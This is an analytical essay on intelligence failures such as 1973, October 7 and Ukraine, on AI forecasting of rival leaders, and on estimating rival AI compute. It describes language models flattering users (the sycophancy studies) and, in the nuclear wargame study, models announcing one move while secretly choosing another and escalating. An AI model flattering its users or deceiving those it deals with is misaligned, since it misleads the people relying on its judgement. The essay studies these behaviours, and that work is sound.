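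Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had a much stronger air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This assumption, known as "the concept", had once described Sadat's thinking fairly well, but he changed his mind in late 1972. He decided that a limited war could force Israel to negotiate over the Sinai Peninsula even if Egypt did not defeat it, as Hanauer and Connell (2024) explain in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre. Analysts kept fitting new evidence into the concept, and Egypt made this easier by disguising its build-up as an exercise.

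The listening devices might have corrected the mistake, but they were off. Egypt had obtained one a few months earlier, and only Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, could now authorise their use. Minutes of the Agranat Commission, which investigated the surprise, show that the chief analyst asked him several times a day to switch them on, according to Ginsburg's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. Zeira refused because he was sure there would be no war and didn't want to risk losing the devices.

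Prime Minister Golda Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, thought the devices were on and would warn them. Suppose Meir had put the chance of war at 20%, and working devices would have detected the preparations nine times out of ten. Hearing nothing would then have lowered her estimate to about 2%. But the devices were off, so hearing nothing should have left it at 20%. According to The Forward, Bar-Joseph says Zeira told his superiors he had activated the devices. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, reopens the questions of whether Zeira deliberately misled his superiors and whether the devices would have given a useful warning at all.

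At 3:50 a.m. on October 6 an aide woke Meir with Marwan's warning that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. His full report, which followed a few hours later, put the chance of an attack at 99%, according to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. The army began calling up its reserves, but its plans assumed at least 48 hours' notice and the attack started at about 2 p.m. Marwan had also warned of an attack in May, when Israel took expensive precautions and nothing happened. Zeira later claimed that Marwan was a double agent, but most intelligence officers reject this.

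### Israel on October 7, 2023

Israel had known the outline of Hamas's invasion plan, which it code-named Jericho Wall, since 2018 and the details since May 2022, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. The 40-page version, which closely matched the eventual invasion, described an attack on a sabbath or holiday that would begin with drones knocking out the border cameras.

In July 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, reported that Hamas's best troops were practising the capture of Israeli villages and warned that they were preparing for war. A senior officer called the scenario imaginary. The young women who watched the border through cameras reported drills almost every day, and a commander threatened one of them with court-martial if she kept talking "nonsense". An informant in Gaza also predicted an attack, but his handlers' managers reasoned that they would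 hear more if it were real. But by then Unit 8200 was collecting less, because it had stopped monitoring Hamas's walkie-talkies and had cut back its coverage of Gaza at night and on weekends.

Israel's leaders believed that Hamas wanted calm and could not carry out the plan. They relied on a $1.5 billion barrier with motion sensors and remote-controlled machine guns, and kept three battalions on the Gaza border and 35 in the West Bank. Hamas quickly destroyed the sensors or cut their power. Even working sensors would have given only a few minutes' warning, according to Hanauer and Connell. The army's worst-case scenario was an attack by several dozen fighters at six to eight places. About 5,500 people came through 114 breaches, according to the army's inquiry as reported by JNS, a Jewish news agency. They killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages.

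Israel had a last chance to anticipate the attack the night before, when dozens of Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards. The security service Shin Bet at first dismissed this because a similar number had done so a year earlier, according to its own inquiry (Michigan Public, 2025). The army chief, Herzi Halevi, discussed the signs with other commanders before dawn, but nobody had told him about Jericho Wall, so he could not compare the signs with the plan. Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports that the head of the operations division had not heard of it either. A former commander of Unit 8200 blamed the lack of a central alert mechanism in an interview for Lappin's *‘There was no focal point on Oct. 7'*.

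Accounts differ on how many people saw the danger. Hanauer and Connell describe numerous junior analysts and sentries who saw it, and call October 7 mainly a failure of leadership. But testimony to a military review panel suggests that only two or three junior members of military intelligence insisted Hamas could carry out the plan. Bar-Joseph says in Milshtein's *50 years and one day* (2026) that many people in military intelligence warned of war in 1973, while most of the directorate was wrong in 2023.

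In November 2025 a panel that had examined 25 internal army inquiries named six main causes, including the army's failure to engage with Jericho Wall, according to Lappin. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Roni Numa, the retired general investigating how the army handled the plan, said he was shocked that people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic experts who understood what they were hearing. These bodies could not investigate politicians. Israel still has no state commission like Agranat's, although a bill to create one passed its first vote by 65 to 50 on November 25, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

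### The American warning about Ukraine

In late 2021, American and British intelligence correctly identified Russia's plan to invade Ukraine, months in advance. Anyone with satellite pictures could see the troops, but Vladimir Putin's intentions were harder to determine. Former officials told The Intercept (2022) that the United States probably could not listen to Putin himself. They thought it had more likely intercepted other Russians' communications as his orders spread to the many people who had to carry them out. President Biden believed the reports and sent the CIA's director to Moscow in November to tell the Russians that the United States knew about the plan.

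Many allies did not believe the warning. A Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2026), describes the European services' disbelief as a deeper failure than the CIA's and MI6's misjudgement of how the war would go. The false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had made some allies wary. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, feared causing panic. According to the Ukrainian outlet prm.ua, Ukraine declared only a mild state of emergency on the eve of the invasion, although its security council had discussed martial law, which would have made it easier to move troops.

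The Americans then misjudged how the war would go. They predicted that Kyiv would fall in a week or two, so the government secretly withdrew some of its intelligence personnel from Ukraine, The Intercept reported. French intelligence correctly expected an invasion to be very costly, but wrongly concluded that Putin would therefore not attempt it. The Americans had good evidence of what Putin had ordered, but they could not have learned from Russian plans how well Ukrainians would fight.

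### Whether such failures are inevitable

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that reorganising intelligence agencies cannot prevent failures like these, because evidence is ambiguous and reforms fade. Above all, leaders often dismiss correct estimates, so the cause is usually their psychology rather than anything the analysts missed. The usual remedies also create problems. For example, if an agency appoints a devil's advocate to challenge every conclusion, leaders may stop listening because they know objecting is that person's job.

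Israel's experience supports him. After the 1973 war, military intelligence created a devil's advocate department, which still existed in 2023. In September 2023 the army set up red teams to question its assumptions about Hamas, but at the end of the month they largely agreed with the prevailing view. A report by the October Council, which represents victims' families, found that soldiers still feared raising warnings nearly three years after the October 7 attack, according to Gordon and Rubinstein's *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (2026).

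Hanauer and Connell reply that better methods would have helped. Nobody told analysts to list the signs that Hamas was carrying out Jericho Wall and then look for them, though this is an ordinary technique. The red teams show that such exercises can fail, but they began only weeks before the attack. Betts's thesis also leaves room for much better warning, because failures can be inevitable and still become rarer or less damaging. A battalion commander who fought on October 7 said that one hour's warning would have changed everything. The 2022 warning shows that success is possible. Successes may be harder to notice than failures, because an enemy that sees it has lost surprise may call off the attack.

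### Which of these breaks AI could mend

AI should help most with overload. Software could have compared the request about ships in Pearl Harbor with thousands of similar requests about other ports to show whether it was unusual. But overload was a minor problem in 2023, when a sergeant had already found the pattern and explained it in plain language. Numa's complaint applies less to current language models, which can both transcribe speech and interpret what the speaker means, though an agency could still rely on these models too much.

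Compartments are technically easy to overcome. A system with access to everything could have linked the SIM cards to Jericho Wall within seconds and alerted Halevi. But agencies separate secrets so that one traitor or intruder cannot take them all. After the September 11 attacks, the American government shared intelligence more widely, and in 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents. An AI that could read everything would be an even better target. According to a review of his 2007 book in a CIA journal, Betts also warns that centralising analysis reduces competition between analysts. One model serving every agency could have the same effect, and its mistakes would appear in every agency at once.

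Analysts' fixed assumptions may persist when agencies adopt AI. A model that learned about Hamas from Israeli assessments written after 2021 would have repeatedly encountered the claim that Hamas was deterred. An agency could give a second model only the raw reports and ask what it concluded from them. This would be much cheaper than a human red team, but a hundred copies of that model would not provide a hundred independent opinions.

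Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants trusted the agreeable models more and preferred to use them again. Most of these conversations were about personal conflicts, so the effect on intelligence work is uncertain. But an officer who assumed Hamas was only posturing, and asked such a model why, would probably get good reasons for that view.

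Deciding whether to respond after repeated false alarms is partly a matter of arithmetic. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, by Blum and Paté-Cornell, treats Pearl Harbor as a choice between warning at once and waiting for more evidence. If unexpected SIM cards are followed by a real attack only one time in 20, raising the alert is still worthwhile when an attack on unprepared troops would do more than 20 times as much harm as the alert. An AI could keep such odds up to date and notice when several weak signs appeared together for the first time, but each alert would still be a burden. An enemy can also hold exercises until its rival grows tired of reacting to them.

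### Whether people would believe the machine

Leaders who will not listen are the hardest problem, and an AI could make it worse, because they may accept its output without checking it (automation bias) or reject it even when it is right (algorithm aversion). In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, although the ship's computer had identified the aircraft correctly, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recount in *What is Human in Judgment?*.

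Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies on 236 US Army cadets at West Point. Each cadet judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9% for members of the public of similar age and education. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

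The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but that result looks doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the cadet. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds, would produce only about 524 cases of advice in total, including those in which the cadet and the AI agreed. The analysis has 516 cases, so it seems to include many in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

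Experience does not remove automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI help to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments, the AI led them to abandon a correct judgement 38 times and to correct a mistaken one 29 times. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected the AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. Automation bias is usually weaker when experts do their normal work, according to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces the bias. An intelligence agency could easily adopt that rule.

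None of these experiments measured how often people do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm, which is the error that matters most in a surprise attack. Meir and Dayan made that error with the listening devices. A government whose AI had been right for years might be even more likely to make it, especially if a rival had found a way to stop the system from raising an alarm.

A leader can also believe a warning and still hesitate because acting on it carries risks. Meir accepted Marwan's message on the morning of the war but refused to strike first, partly because she feared losing American support. A better forecast would not have removed that fear. A state that keeps its AI secret may also be unable to show its allies how it reached its conclusion.

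All these governments were defending themselves or an ally, so they had to judge what an enemy would do and when. A state that planned to attack would have an easier task, because it could choose the date and wait until its leaders trusted the intelligence, as Israel did before its later campaigns against Hezbollah and Iran. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for a leading state that uses its advantage to attack than for one that relies on it for warning.

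## Predicting the decisions of foreign leaders

When a rival leader has not yet made a decision, even trusted analysts can only estimate the odds of each choice. On October 16, 1962, the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy told his advisers that the United States was certainly going to take out the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead. If Soviet intelligence had bugged the room on the first day, it would have understood his thinking correctly but wrongly predicted an attack on the missiles.

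Premise 2 requires AI to reach correct judgements. A correct judgement about a future decision is a probability, because the decision depends on arguments and events that haven't happened yet, including what other states do. Someone who gives many events a 30% chance is well calibrated if about three in ten of them happen, but we can't tell from a single invasion whether 30% was the right figure.

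"Predicting a rival" can mean three tasks. Event forecasting is estimating the odds of something like a coup or an invasion. Leader modelling is estimating what a particular person would choose in a given situation. Finding leverage is working out what would make that person choose differently, and it matters most for a decisive strategic advantage. A state could be good at forecasting coups across Africa and still not know how to change a decision in Beijing.

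### Forecasting wars from earlier wars

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Its machine-learning models use records of past violence and data on economies, climate, geography and political institutions. PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023.

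Much of that success may come from predicting more of the same, since wars tend to continue. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models in an earlier contest did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. Iran, where war broke out in February 2026, was not among the ten countries that VIEWS had forecast to be the deadliest that year.

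Deaths from conflict are hard to predict partly because they are rare, with 87% of the monthly country records containing none. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) cites results in which VIEWS, given one place with fighting and one without, ranked the violent one as riskier about 95% of the time. But its average precision was only 0.277, which means roughly that 28% of the places it flagged had conflict. A model based only on where and when people had fought before scored 0.270. On the Kenya–Somalia border in early 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only seven squares had that many, according to *The geometry of conflict* (2026).

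Forecasts like these can help an aid agency decide where to send food. They are much less useful to a government trying to judge whether China will blockade Taiwan, because there is no earlier blockade to learn from.

### Calculating who wins the argument

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, an American political scientist, has tried since the 1980s to forecast decisions by modelling the bargaining behind them. His expected-utility model, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, starts with a list of everyone with influence over the decision. Experts estimate which outcome each person wants, how much power that person has and how much he or she cares about the decision. The model then calculates who would gain by challenging whom, and who would give way.

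A simpler method takes the average of what people want, weighted by their power and their interest in the issue. Suppose 0 means leaving a neighbour alone and 100 means a full invasion. The president wants 80 and has a weight of 90. The generals want 40 and business leaders want 10, and each group has a weight of 30. The average is 58, which might mean a limited border operation. If the president really wanted 60, the average would be 46. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the president's wishes, which outsiders may know little about in a dictatorship.

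In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita named Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani as the likely successors to Iran's ruler, Ruhollah Khomeini, who died five years later. Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, reported in a since-declassified study that forecasts from Bueno de Mesquita's model were right about 90% of the time. Critics complained that Bueno de Mesquita had not published enough detail for others to reproduce his results. Much of the accuracy may also come from the experts who supply the model's inputs. When Robert Thomson and colleagues compared models on European Union decisions in 2006, a simple weighted average did at least as well as more elaborate bargaining models.

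AI could estimate these numbers from intercepts and update them daily for thousands of decisions. The method would then take much less work, but it would still need good evidence of what top leaders want.

### Language models and superforecasters

Language models can read the news and reason about it, so they can forecast events that don't fit a statistical table. Researchers often compare them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an invasion an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

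Models have caught up quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the best model on the ForecastBench test, scored 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction platforms, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median.

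Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their answers. It adds that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, so a model may score well by copying those prices. Many of the questions also concern weather, sport or finance, where access to data matters more than judgement.

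The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by running live tournaments. In spring 2026 its organisers gave a team of ten professional forecasters 99 of the bots' questions and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. The table shows how the best bots have done as a team against the professionals, where zero means equal performance. The figures are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

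| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is small enough to be due to chance, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close.

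A state with good AI can have expert-level forecasts on thousands of questions at once. These are valuable but give little advantage over rivals, since the bot that won Metaculus's spring tournament used commercial models and search services. The tournament's questions also covered matters such as Tesla's car deliveries and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares, and few resembled a secret decision by a handful of people.

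Average scores can also hide the skill that matters most in intelligence work. If one tense situation in 100 ends in war, a forecaster who always answers 1% scores about 0.0099. One who answers 50% before every real war and 1% the rest of the time scores about 0.0026. The second forecaster would be far more useful to a government, but the difference of 0.007 is about a third of the superforecasters' former lead over GPT-4.5.

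### Virtual presidents

The CIA has built a tool that lets its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. The tool helps with the profiles that analysts have long written from secret and public material. The agency's technology chief praised how quickly and cheaply his staff had produced it, but did not say how often its answers were right.

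A language model given a leader's speeches can imitate how the leader talks. It is much less clear whether it would make the same choices, because leaders give speeches to persuade people and may conceal what they really want. A fluent imitation could also make analysts too confident. The tool may be more useful for rehearsing a negotiation or suggesting possibilities than for predicting what a leader will do.

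Experiments with models playing national leaders give more reason for caution. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the rulers of fictional nuclear powers in 21 crises lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, each player forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender, at −95 points, to all-out nuclear war, at 1,000. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

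Forecasts that were usually good could fail when they mattered most. GPT-5.2 tended to show restraint in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against the other models, but it won 75% of games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for backing down. Gemini cited that pattern and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents then turned into all-out war.

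These games show how models reason in a contest, and real leaders have behaved very differently. In 95% of the games, at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, but no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. No player chose even a minimal concession, whereas Nikita Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 by agreeing to withdraw Soviet missiles. The models were playing to win a game, with no cities or families at risk. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says such simulations need calibrating against human behaviour.

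The choice of model also changed the outcome. In the same alliance crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack in a 16-turn game. If a virtual president refused to compromise, an analyst would need to know whether the refusal came from evidence about the president or from the model's tendencies. Running the same profile on several models would be an easy check, though models trained on similar texts might make the same mistake.

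Finding leverage is even harder. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, so an analyst using these models might conclude that threats rarely work. Nobody can fully check that conclusion against history, because we can't observe what a threatened leader would have done without the threat.

### Too few cases, and leaders who change

Leaders make few decisions as important as starting a war, so a tool that predicts such decisions can be tested on only a few cases. If it correctly predicted seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, that would be weak evidence of skill, because coin tosses would do at least that well about 17% of the time. Testing the tool on old crises is also difficult, because a model may have learned the outcomes from its training data. *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* describes such leaks as a problem for earlier claims that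 AI had matched superforecasters.

A state with extensive access could study thousands of a foreign leader's smaller decisions, such as appointments and responses to border incidents. That would help it predict routine behaviour, but a leader facing defeat or death may act very differently, much as GPT-5.2 acted differently under a deadline.

Leaders can also break their own pattern on purpose. In November 1977 Anwar Sadat, who had surprised Israel with a war four years earlier, offered to go to Jerusalem to discuss peace. Israel's army chief, Mordechai Gur, publicly warned that the offer might be another deception. His suspicion fitted Sadat's record, but Sadat made the trip, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979.

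### A rival that expects to be predicted

A rival can also make prediction less useful by leaving some of its choices to chance. Suppose it can attack by a northern or a southern route, and the leading state can guard only one. An attack gains the rival 3 points if the northern route is unguarded, 1 point if the southern route is unguarded, and nothing if the route it takes is guarded. The leading state knows how often the rival chooses each route, but not which it will choose this time. It places its guard to keep the rival's average gain as low as possible.

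| Share of attacks in the north | Rival's gain if the guard is north | Rival's gain if the guard is south | Gain against the better guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rival does best by attacking in the north a quarter of the time. An analyst who always predicts an attack in the south will be right 75% of the time, but the prediction is worthless because the rival gains 0.75 on average wherever the guard stands. Better AI would not help as long as the choice was truly random. The rival has reason to randomize if it merely suspects that the leading state can predict its choice, even if it never discovers the prediction.

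Even if the rival randomises, the threat of prediction leaves it worse off. If the leading state knew nothing and chose where to put its guard by tossing a coin, the rival could always attack in the north and gain 1.5 on average. The threat of prediction halves that. People are also bad at behaving randomly. For example, they tend to avoid repeating themselves, and an AI could exploit the pattern. The rival would therefore need to use dice or a random-number generator and obey the result.

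A state can make itself harder to predict by choosing at random between attack routes or places to park a missile launcher, but no sensible president would decide at random whether to invade a neighbour, because the consequences differ too much. Sometimes a state wants others to predict its decisions, as when it promises to retaliate against a nuclear attack. A rival that learns its decision has been predicted may also carry on anyway, as Vladimir Putin did in Ukraine.

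### What logistics gives away

Governments need time and equipment to carry out large decisions, so some of their actions are easier to predict than their leaders' thinking. In late January 2022, American officials told Reuters that Russia had sent blood supplies to its forces near Ukraine, which an ordinary exercise would be less likely to need.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% chance of invasion. A large build-up precedes 90% of invasions but also occurs in 10% of cases where no invasion follows, so seeing one raises the estimate to about 32%. If the army then takes a step that 80% of invaders would take, but only 5% of armies bluffing or exercising would, the estimate rises to about 88%. A rival could imitate such steps, but convincing imitations cost money and wear out troops.

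Logistics also rules out some actions, whatever a leader wants. A state without enough ships to carry an army across a strait cannot invade an island next month. This makes premise 2 fairly plausible for large conventional operations, at least in the final weeks. It is much less plausible for a nuclear launch, because crews keep some missiles ready every day and a president can order them to fire within minutes. A state trying to dominate a nuclear rival would most need to predict that order, and might see almost no preparation for it.

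## Watching a rival's AI program from outside

A large AI programme needs buildings, electricity and chips for years before it produces results, whereas a nuclear launch may come with almost no visible preparation. Other states can watch much of this AI build-up from outside. This bears on premise 3 of the transparency argument, because a rival that notices an AI lead early has more time to catch up or hide. The leader also has to watch its rivals, since it may otherwise rely on a lead it doesn't have.

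### From cooling fans to chips

An AI data centre turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, so it needs a lot of cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the group's analysts tell a data centre from a warehouse on satellite images by looking for cooling fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together. They count the cooling units, measure the fans and use data on hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI expects 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

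*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies the method to one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings, but one zone has so few cooling towers that it probably holds no powerful AI chips, so counting buildings alone would overestimate the site's computing power. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists signs that three of them are running, such as parked cars and coloured smears over the fans. A satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so only a turning fan leaves a smear.

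The table shows the steps from cooling to chips. The last row expresses the chips in H100-equivalents, a common unit based on the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling on four buildings | The cooling model is accurate | 286 megawatts for computers |
| Racks in use | 76%, the reported rate for the area | 216 megawatts |
| Buildings running | Three of the four | 170 megawatts |
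| Number of Huawei Ascend chips | About 1,500 watts each, including servers and networking | 113,000 |
| H100-equivalents | About 0.76 for each Ascend 910C, the main type | 81,000 |

The 1,500 watts per chip follows from Epoch AI's totals. The group's 90% range for the last figure is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. But Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times the central estimate and about eight times the top of the range, so the estimate is good enough to show which site is bigger.

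Satellites measure heat, so analysts have to infer the type of chip, in this case from Huawei's sales. The same 170 megawatts could run roughly 80,000 Nvidia B200 chips, at about 2,100 watts each including their share of the servers' power. Each B200 has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so together they would match about 200,000 H100s. A government that secretly filled such a building with smuggled Nvidia chips would have about two and a half times as much computing power as analysts estimated from the pictures.

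Misidentified equipment causes other errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably small and unreported.

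### Electricity, purchases and people

A hundred thousand H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They draw it day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less after hours. Grid records can therefore reveal a data centre, although cryptocurrency mines have a similarly steady load. Power contracts and generator permits also show how large a site its owner plans to build, though those plans may change. A state could keep a site out of grid records by generating the power itself. The reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply a site of this size.

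Heat can show whether a building is in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining infrared images with inspections of suspicious sites. An operator could try to hide the heat by releasing it into a river or the sea, though the warm water may leave its own infrared trace.

Sales records show who bought chips, but often not where the chips are. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' spending. A buyer can conceal its identity by using a shell company or a smuggler.

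Job advertisements and professional profiles show how many researchers an organisation employs and what they work on. A government can hide a secret team by leaving its members on a university's payroll, but colleagues may notice when a dozen specialists stop attending conferences. Publications show which methods a country's researchers have mastered. Researchers can stop publishing to keep their work secret, but the absence of papers can also reveal the work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb.

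A released model is the only one of these traces that outsiders can test directly. The tests give only a lower bound on the developer's capability, because the developer may have a better model it has not released.

### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every kind of chip that Chinese organisations can use. The figures are in H100-equivalents.

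| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers have sold. Its range runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones, which assumes all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

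Nick Corvino took the opposite approach in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimating how much computing China's AI companies need. He also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring because the two analysts worked separately, but both estimates are so uncertain that such a close match must be partly luck.

A Chinese official said in a speech that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. That total equals about 1.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, but only about 800,000 if he meant 8-bit, which an H100 does twice as fast. The larger figure is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

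Chip smuggling is especially hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts it at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate blends two methods. One adds up public allegations of diverted chips, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts the total for false claims and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by how much each sells. In one alleged case, a Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. New cases can change the totals a lot. When American prosecutors charged Supermicro employees over a $2.5 billion scheme, ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

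Rented chips are even harder to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. Renting was legal in May 2026, when Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese provider. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant chips for large training runs, but Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in South-East Asia. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Washington and American AI companies moved against smuggling, overseas rental and distillation in November. If the crackdown works, more of China's computing power will be inside China, where satellites can look for it but American cloud companies cannot see who is using it.

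### Whether anyone would find a covert data centre

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a data centre must be to escape outsiders' notice. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which look odd beside a 2,000-square-metre building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

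Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for satellite detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their main evidence is an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

The limit also assumes that the owner isn't hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. They trace most of the world's AI chips to an owner and estimate that about a million remain unaccounted for, so a secret cluster could have roughly a million chips at most.

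*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents under water, but that this would make sense only if concealment mattered more than cost. Large training runs need frequent repairs by hand, and the maintenance might reveal the site. A mine or an excavated cavern would be much easier to maintain. It might be easier to detect once running, but the builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining.

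Together, the two studies suggest that a secret copy of Colossus 2 is very unlikely but a secret Horinger is possible, though neither estimates the probability of detection. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have matched the world's largest in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, but would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's computing power today.

### What the buildings don't reveal

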